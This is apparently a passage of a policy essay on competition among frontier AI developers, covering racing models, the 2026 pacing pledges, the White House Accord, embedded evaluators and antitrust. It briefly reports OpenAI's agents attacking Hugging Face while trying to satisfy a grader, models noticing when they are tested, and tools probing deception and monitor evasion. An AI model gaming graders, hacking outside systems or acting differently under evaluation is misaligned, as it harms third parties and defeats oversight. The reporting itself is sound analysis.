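An earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), deals with distrust. Each firm decides when to stop for good, and stopping removes any further risk. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain time, though rivalry makes that time later. In one example, the latest stopping time is 1.0 units of time into the race if the firms always split the market equally, and about 3.5 if the more advanced firm gets a larger share. If the firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may keep racing until disaster strikes.

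Suppose each firm suspects that its rival might never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium, even if both are willing to stop. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race until disaster. With high trust, two firms that are willing to stop will very rarely race forever.

This result bears directly on the choice between safety-minded and dismissive developers, because a company has to be willing to stop and its rivals have to believe that it is. By this reasoning, developers may have done harm by weakening their promises in 2026, even if nobody would ever have kept them, because each broken promise gives rivals another reason to expect a race.

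When trust is moderate, monitoring that detects somewhat faster can make things worse, because each firm loses less by continuing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Immediate stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information made races more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh mostly find that it helps, but the two models involve different kinds of information. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and can use this only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh let firms see what their rivals are doing and reward or punish it. Proof that a rival has slowed down is therefore likely to be more useful than knowing that it is three weeks behind.

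### How much faster do three developers go?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify the effect of competition. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers. In the model, going slower gives safety research more time, which makes every later stage less dangerous.

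The developers have two reasons to go faster than they would if they decided together. One is that they are competing for a commercial prize. A developer that arrives a year before two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning it, compared with 33% if all three arrive together. If all three speed up equally, their chances stay the same and the prize doesn't grow. The other reason is that a catastrophe would destroy all three companies, but each counts only its own loss, about a third of the total, when it decides how fast to go. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

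| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and 75% risk in the first row are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That example also imagines a government capping each company's risk. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that three developers would choose to race at that speed. He says the numbers describe a scenario and aren't estimates, so the 75% is no evidence that a real race would be that dangerous. The model's own result is the comparison with a common rule, which would stretch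 the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 5.8%.

The gap is smaller if the race is less dangerous to begin with. When the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, the common rule cuts it to 3.8%.

Both causes of the race matter. Removing only the contest cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, and removing only the hazard externality cuts it to 33%. The causes reinforce each other, because a company that counts only a third of the danger responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed, so these reductions overlap. Gan averages over the order of removal and attributes 65% of the extra risk to the contest in the 75% scenario and 44% in the 25% scenario.

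In the model, developers never settle on spending half of their computing power on research if the period at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, however strong or weak the contest between them. Some of the AI Futures Project's published forecasts for this period have medians as short as nine months.

Delay helps only if safety research makes good use of the time. Without progress in safety, going slower would only prolong the danger, and in Gan's model neither racing developers nor developers under a common rule would then slow down. The common rule's 0.06% also amounts to almost stopping development. Gan leaves out the revenue that companies earn in the meantime, and real companies would find it hard to sell the same models for almost six years. The rule with a 12-month limit is easier to imagine and still cuts the risk from 75% to 47%.

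Racing developers respond to lower risk by speeding up, which offsets part of the benefit of more safety research. In Gan's model, when every developer raises safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, they also raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk falls to 53.6%, but it would fall to 4.1% if a common rule also set their speed. If safety research becomes more productive instead, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit. For the same reason, he expects no slowdown from the accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed.

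A safety method that spreads to every developer also makes each of them more willing to hurry, which limits what a race to the top can achieve, though most of the benefit remains. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research instead makes restraint easier, because they assume that it raises the speed at which firms can advance safely but doesn't reduce the danger of exceeding that speed. Real safety research probably does both to some extent, raising the safe speed and making it less dangerous to exceed.

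### Would it help if one developer held back?

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build AGI. AGI means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. They find that if one firm convincingly commits to going slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, which may leave all the firms better off, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work.

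Gan is less optimistic. In his model, when one developer shows a little restraint, its rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of a company's value, and speed up if the prize is small. His main scenario is exactly on the boundary between the two, so a little restraint has no effect on rivals, but a lot of restraint slows them somewhat. If one developer cuts capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

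An 18-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe would still be huge. But by a rough calculation from Gan's figures, about 14 of those points come from the developer no longer creating danger itself, and only about four from its rivals slowing down. The 14-point figure depends on the assumptions that each developer creates a third of the danger and that, contrary to the replacement argument, nobody takes the developer's place.

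A developer that held back would also ruin its commercial prospects, arriving about four years after its rivals with roughly a 1% chance of winning the prize. A company that cared only about profit would never do this, but one that cared enough about preventing a catastrophe might, if it believed numbers like Gan's.

### More developers, or shared discoveries

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing the same resources among more firms increases the risk, because each firm spends a larger share on speed. Gan finds that risk also rises with the number of developers when each new one brings its own computing power. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% when two developers race, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five.

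Those figures are based on the assumption that a new developer adds danger only by making the others hurry. Gan also calculates the risk if every developer adds a fixed amount of danger of its own. Each developer may then slow down a little as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in all the cases he calculated, from one developer to five.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that building AGI is worth the risk to the firm that succeeds only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value of building AGI is negative, but the firms race anyway. As Dziuda explains in the UChicago Harris summary, a firm that stays out would suffer from a catastrophe too, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why company heads warn about AI while spending billions on it, and why they might sincerely want regulation that binds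 everyone. It doesn't show that they are sincere, since a company that wanted to hold back smaller competitors might ask for the same thing.

The critical number also matters for policies that limit computing power. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk when there are few firms, because they spend enough of the extra on safety, but raises it when there are many. Restricting chips could therefore make a small field more dangerous and a crowded one safer, and nobody has shown which kind of field the present market is.

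Gan's more unusual remedy is for every developer to publish its discoveries about AI capabilities immediately. Nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each discovery would also advance everyone's AI at once, so a developer would have to consider all of the danger its research created. In the model, the developers then slow to the pace that a common rule would set.

Gan accepts that real publication would fall short of this. Companies publish late, keep some of their research private, and can't stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish. His model also leaves out misuse, since it treats the danger as AI pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. Publishing every advance would help people who want to build weapons and help dismissive developers catch up. The proposal seems more useful as an explanation of why secrecy encourages racing than as a policy.

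### What people do in a simulated race

Experiments can test whether people behave as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people recruited online played in pairs as competing companies. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later one. Whoever was further ahead at the end won a prize worth far more than the payments from individual rounds.

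A winner who had made unsafe choices risked losing everything. The chance rose in proportion to how often the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen it in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Before the experiment, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to gambling to predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction, and the 60% and 90% groups played almost identically.

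When the researchers looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players copied their opponents. For a player who was level with their opponent and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Players were also more likely to switch to safe development if their opponents had played safe, which is roughly what supporters of a race to the top hope for.

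The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind tended to take more risks when both sides had just played safe, but the effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers found all of these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need retesting before anyone relies on them.

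The game also left out the most important feature of the AI race, because a player's unsafe choices endangered only that player. The experiment therefore can't show whether people hold back when their recklessness might destroy everyone. It does suggest that making a risk more severe for the person who takes it may not slow a race much, at least among strangers playing for small stakes.

### Language models in the same race

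Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The seven AI models varied enormously:

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
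| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. Individual people varied much more than runs of the same AI model did, so GPT-5.4-nano's average is weak evidence of how closely it behaves like a person.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five AI players, which might have tested the prediction that more competitors make a race more dangerous, but adding players had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). But when the researchers told it to play an executive with a large appetite for risk, it took more risks when it was leading.

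These results are hard to interpret because a model can give a sensible-looking answer without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. The seven models in the table may be better at this, but the detailed check didn't cover them. Several are also small, cheap models, well behind the leading systems of late 2026. The experiment is a poor guide to how AI systems would behave if developers let them make decisions in a real race.

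### Do buyers reward safety?

The models of racing treat safety as a cost. In ordinary markets, however, customers pay more for products that work reliably, so a company can gain by making its product safer.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that sells to several competing businesses. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. This damages the agency's reputation, so it will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes. The developer can then earn money from safety even if nobody holds it responsible for the mistakes.

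The travel agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants to be more reliable than its competitors. The developer may invest too little, because it pays for improvements that benefit every customer but can't collect the full value of those improvements in fees. Fiercer competition can also cut the agencies' profits so much that total investment in safety falls.

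This only partly answers the models of racing. The main model has a single developer, whose customers compete with each other, so it doesn't show that competition between Anthropic and OpenAI makes either safer. Tsoy also explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, an opinion article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Will Rinehart (2026) argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies a strong reason to build better tools for making those models behave well. His main example is Petri, an AI system that puts another model through realistic situations and tries to provoke deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour. A separate model scores the results, and these scores improved substantially during 2025 for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, even as their models became more capable.

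That is real progress, but competition may not be the cause. xAI faced the same pressure to release models and, as Rinehart acknowledges, was "a different story altogether". Developers' own priorities would explain the difference between xAI and the other three at least as well as market rewards for safety would. Training models to do well on an automated test may also teach them to satisfy the grader, as OpenAI's agents were trying to do when they attacked Hugging Face.

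Buyers' dislike of deceptive models may have helped persuade OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and deception could become much more dangerous in more capable systems. But buyers have less reason to pay for protection against harm that falls mainly on other people, and they can't judge models that a developer uses only internally. The market can even give developers a reason to weaken safeguards against misuse, since a customer who wants to write malware would prefer a model with fewer of them. Rinehart himself says there is no guarantee that the improvement will continue as models become much more capable.

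## Can the developers slow down together by choice?

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter promising that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter's example of a typical trigger was a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a rival that was careful enough and close enough to building AGI. It has not stepped aside for anyone, and it matches Anthropic's prices within about a week. The charter left OpenAI to decide for itself whether a rival qualified, and the most obvious candidate, Anthropic, was founded by people who had quit OpenAI. The charter also assumed that one project would be visibly ahead. When three companies are weeks apart, each can think the others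 should assist it.

A joint slowdown avoids that problem because the companies can agree to go slower without agreeing on who deserves to win. In 2026, the heads of four of them said publicly that they wanted to go slower.

### From a staff petition to Amodei's essay

Employees of frontier AI companies moved first, when 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. They included Amodei and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

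The statement asked for the option of slowing down but did not call for a slowdown. It said every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that he would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

OpenAI then slowed down by itself for a while. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited an attack by the company's agents on Hugging Face and early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach "Critical", the top danger level for hacking in its safety framework. OpenAI later concluded that Astra had crossed that line, Business Standard reports. In his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), published on 6 September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep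 scaling at maximum speed "for much longer", and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

That same week, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". Another Anthropic employee, Jon Benton, had left shortly before and accused AI companies of underinvesting in safety. These events drew attention in Congress. Legislators begged the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced systems illegal (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

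In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei says that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. When people proposed slowing down in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. That year's models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He changed his mind because today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study.

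Two things changed his mind. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face attack convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents with the same bad tendencies could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

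His plan has three steps, which the companies needn't take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators, outsiders who check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with some way of checking that everybody complies.

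The second step is the one that would slow the race. Amodei acknowledges that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. That lead averages seven months on Epoch AI's figures, and Amodei wants a slowdown of a year or two. American companies could slow down that much and stay ahead only if Chinese developers slowed down too, either by agreement or, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues they would, because they had less American progress to copy.

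### What did his rivals agree to?

Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk's support was surprising because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.

| | What he praised | What he committed his company to |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | All three steps | Embedded evaluators |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The need to "pace the frontier" | Embedded evaluators, and no sale of shares to the public in 2026 |
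| Elon Musk, SpaceX (xAI) | "Dario is right"; competitors should review each other's models before release | Nothing |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The essay's direction, though "the details need working through"; a standards body that could eventually coordinate a slowdown | Nothing |

Nothing in the right-hand column limits how fast a company can develop AI. Embedded evaluators can report publicly whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but as of September no company had made such a promise with a numerical limit. Altman came closest to giving something up when he said OpenAI had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company.

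xAI is behind, so it has an obvious reason to like a plan under which the leaders slow down. Musk may still be sincere, but his tweet endorsing the plan is weaker evidence than Altman's, because OpenAI was at the front and had more to lose.

### The White House Accord

President Trump refused to back a slowdown. Instead, he got the companies to sign a document about self-policing.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September, was signed by Trump, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the term Trump now prefers for AI, and that same day he ordered federal agencies to use it.

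Each company that trains frontier models agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other people's systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

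Anthropic and OpenAI already did much of this or had just promised to. xAI would have to change more, since outside experts had found no evidence that summer that it had a meaningful safety team. If Musk keeps his word, the Accord could improve safety more at xAI, the weakest signatory, than at the strongest.

Companies face no penalty for breaking the Accord. It creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, so each company can pick an auditor it finds agreeable. The Accord also doesn't limit the pace of development, so a company could build all four layers and then train its next model as fast as its chips allow.

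The Accord's signatories said it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" one day, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", but David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as sufficient.

A New York Times report weakened the case for self-policing. According to the report, OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before their models began hacking outsiders. It appeared while Altman was on stage presenting new products designed to act more independently, as Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The Accord's first two layers consist of this kind of internal warning, which works only if executives listen.

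### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's first step has progressed the furthest. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company computers, office space and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

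Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly that it thinks a redaction was unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks.

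Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access, and only METR is in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier, where an evaluator studies a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

This arrangement is weaker than bank supervision. A bank can't choose its examiner, and the examiner has the power of the state behind it. Anthropic invited METR and could presumably withdraw the invitation. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. To its credit, Anthropic seems to have given ground during the negotiations. Another weakness is that six people have to keep up with about 5,300 employees and a great many AI agents.

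METR has already investigated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and the result matters for pacing. METR estimated that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. It thinks AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

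Anthropic's policy of February 2026 imposes its strictest remaining duties at a doubling. Ajeya Cotra of METR took the findings to mean that Anthropic had probably crossed this threshold already. Her reading is open to dispute, since the range is wide and AI may account for only part of the doubling. But even if Anthropic had clearly crossed the threshold, the policy wouldn't require it to stop, because its duty to delay lapses when close rivals are careless.

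The same investigation shows the limits of the access. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration, and METR said the redactions covered some of the findings that had most shaped its view of the risk.

OpenAI has been slower, or at least quieter. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, describes its announcement as allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators".

### Anthropic's six weeks

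Amodei repeated in his second essay on pacing, on 30 November, that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He also proposed an outline for legislation and listed what Anthropic would do without waiting for a law.

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The company also moved more than 100 specialists to safety work and fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its systems, according to the Russian-language site InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026). It also introduced a 14-day cooling-off period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model for research aimed at making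 later models more capable.

Unlike the promise Anthropic made in June, this one does not depend on every rival slowing down too. It is also small. Anthropic's researchers can presumably keep using the previous model during the 14 days, so the company gives up only the new model's advantage over the old one for two weeks. Six weeks is a more serious sacrifice, but pretraining is only one way to improve a model, and Anthropic can keep working on the others in the meantime.

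Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the harsher complaint that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when training begins. The company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to go ahead, and which research counts as safety work exempt from the 14-day rule. A slowdown that rivals can't see is also a poor way to get them to join, since restraint lasts in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms only when each can watch the other.

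### What exactly would they slow down?

A company that promises to go at half speed needs a way to measure its speed. Public benchmarks are a poor measure because developers saturate them within a year or two. Regulators long favoured computing power, but Kaplan has disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, some of them at the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, so a lot of progress would continue under a limit on computing power.

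In November Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it has never seen. The model predicts each fragment of the text from the ones before it. If it gave the fragment that actually came next a probability *p*, its loss on that fragment is −log *p*. Developers average this over the whole text, and a lower average means better predictions. Perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale. A model with a perplexity of 4 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely fragments.

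Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5, and suggested that each developer adopt "common limits". A developer would promise not to train a model below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to reach an agreed milestone. Then it could move on to the next limit. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Altman suggested discussing this under the Accord, whose signatories had agreed to meet regularly and set standards.

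Kaplan replied on 4 December. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own losses and explained why loss makes a bad limit by itself. The main problem is reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. It can make a model far more capable and leave the pretraining loss where it was. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index:

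| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If the developers had agreed on a limit of 0.89, they would have had to hold back GPT-4.5 but could have gone ahead with o3, which was much more capable.

The problem gets worse if developers respond to the limit. A company that can't improve its pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, the stage where models learn to chase scores. Anthropic's models with stronger pretraining have done better on its automated tests for misalignment. The small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the large Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan warns that the comparison is hard to interpret because the models increasingly notice when somebody is testing them. Still, a limit on loss might well restrain the safer stage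 of training and speed up the more dangerous one.

Anthropic's six-week delay has the same weakness, since it also restrains only pretraining. Developers could also spend such a delay finding better training methods, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, drawing on Kaplan's reply.

Two companies' losses also aren't directly comparable, because developers cut text into fragments differently, and a model that uses longer fragments makes fewer but harder predictions. The companies would need to agree on a test text and a unit of measurement, and keep the text out of everyone's training data. Mowshowitz raises the comparison problem but still thinks the measure is highly useful. He quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who considers it much better than computing power because it reflects gains in efficiency.

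Kaplan would have developers score finished models on a capabilities index, test directly whether a model can evade monitoring, track how much AI is accelerating their research, host embedded evaluators, and wait before using a new model internally to build the next one. These five measures together are harder to game than a single number, but they are also harder to write into an agreement, because they will sometimes give conflicting results and somebody has to decide which one counts.

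Perhaps the most encouraging thing is that the two companies shared their loss curves at all. OpenAI hesitated to publish its curves because they show competitors where it stands, but it did, and Anthropic responded with its own within weeks. However, Armstrong and colleagues found in their model that knowing a rival's strength can make developers in a close race more reckless. The loss curves can help the companies hold back only if the companies set a limit based on them, which they haven't yet done.

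### Is it legal to agree to slow down?

Competitors who agree to produce less are normally breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and bare restrictions on output, as illegal "per se", so the companies can't defend themselves by showing that the agreement did some good. Courts judge most other cooperation by the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits for competition against its harms.

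*AI Pacing Agreements*, written by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering such a deal, warns that a court could see pacing as a restriction on output, in which case safety arguments probably wouldn't save the agreement. The wording matters because a judge would view "We will collectively slow capability development" very differently from a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable.

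The most worrying precedent for the developers is a 1978 Supreme Court case. A national society of engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that cut-price engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected this defense because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, so an industry can't argue that competition is unsafe in its own case. AI companies that agreed to slow down together would have to make more or less the same argument.

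On 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown, potentially at the expense of their paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Public tweets of approval are far from being an agreement, and each company remains free to slow down by itself. But a plaintiff could cite those tweets if the companies later slowed down at the same time.

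Amodei foresaw this and wrote that some kinds of coordination would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. The request was called "moat-digging" by Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust enforcers.

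His counterpart at the Justice Department, Stanley Woodward, was friendlier. He thought existing law had room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who held a similar post under the previous administration, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects these views and points to a model from 2014, when the two agencies assured companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks.

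Kanter is probably right about most safety work. But the 2014 assurance covers things like descriptions of malware, and doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate their pace or release dates. Existing law readily permits cooperation that slows nobody down, but strongly disfavors the kind that Amodei's second step involves.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. A letter would give the developers some reassurance, but private plaintiffs could still sue. One expert preferred regulation in advance and thought the whole approach was mistaken, because the major developers had shown that they don't respond to the right incentives. A legal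 limit on the pace of AI development would also remove most of the antitrust problem, since the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

### Who gains from a slower race?

Ferguson's complaint about moats is the most common objection to pacing. Hanley and Rao (2026), whose politics are quite different from Ferguson's, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Companies that agree to slow down can spend less on research, keep selling their existing models, and worry less about being overtaken. This is what a cartel does. One of the Chamber's experts noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

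The reply is that slowing the leading developers helps their competitors. If Anthropic and OpenAI paused development for six months, Meta, xAI and the open-weight developers would match most of their products. Leaders who only wanted to protect their position would do better to continue at full speed and lobby for rules that burden smaller companies. The objection that pacing protects incumbents is therefore stronger against some versions of pacing than others. Incumbents would find it hard to keep competitors out with a limit that applies only to the most capable models, but could do so effectively with expensive audits for everybody or a private group of incumbents that decides who may train what.

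On the day of Amodei's essay, Sacks said that OpenAI and Anthropic should slow down without waiting for the government, and that if they didn't, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Since then OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic has postponed its training run. Neither had an exemption or a law to protect it. This partly answers Sacks, but both companies kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

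Those dates are the basis of the other accusation, that pacing is advertising for investors. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already listed a delay of "more than a month" to pretraining among the risks to the business. Five weeks later, after the shares had been sold, the essay presented the same delay as an act of leadership. The shares rose about 7% that day, but index funds had to buy them at the close, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the essay.

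But a company that lies to investors in a prospectus risks being sued, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic really did postpone something. The accusation also fits Altman's behaviour badly, because he gave safety as a reason to put off his share sale. OpenAI was still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, however. Mixed motives are to be expected, and a slowdown that also pleased shareholders would be no less useful and would probably last longer than one that didn't.

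Part of this dispute is about facts that METR's staff at Anthropic may be able to check. They could publicly report when the January training run starts and whether the company kept its new models out of capabilities research for 14 days.

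## What would binding rules on competing developers look like?

Binding rules would let developers keep competing but require a minimum level of caution from all of them. That helps even if the leading companies are careful, because the rules also bind the companies that aren't. Meta took 17 months to follow Anthropic in publishing a safety framework, and several developers still had none this summer.

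A minimum standard also means that a careful developer doesn't bear the burden of restraint alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that slows down while its rival races gets the worst outcome, so both may race even though they would prefer that both slow down. A law could make them slow down even if neither trusted the other. But such a law would have to limit speed, and current laws mostly require disclosure.

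### What the law already requires

Three American states have passed laws that DLA Piper (2026) finds very similar in scope and substance: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which adds audits. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) sets out California's penalties, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* sets out Illinois's, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives New York's terms. The European Commission gained new powers over AI developers on 2 August, as described in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

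| | Whom it covers | What it requires | Maximum penalty | Does it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
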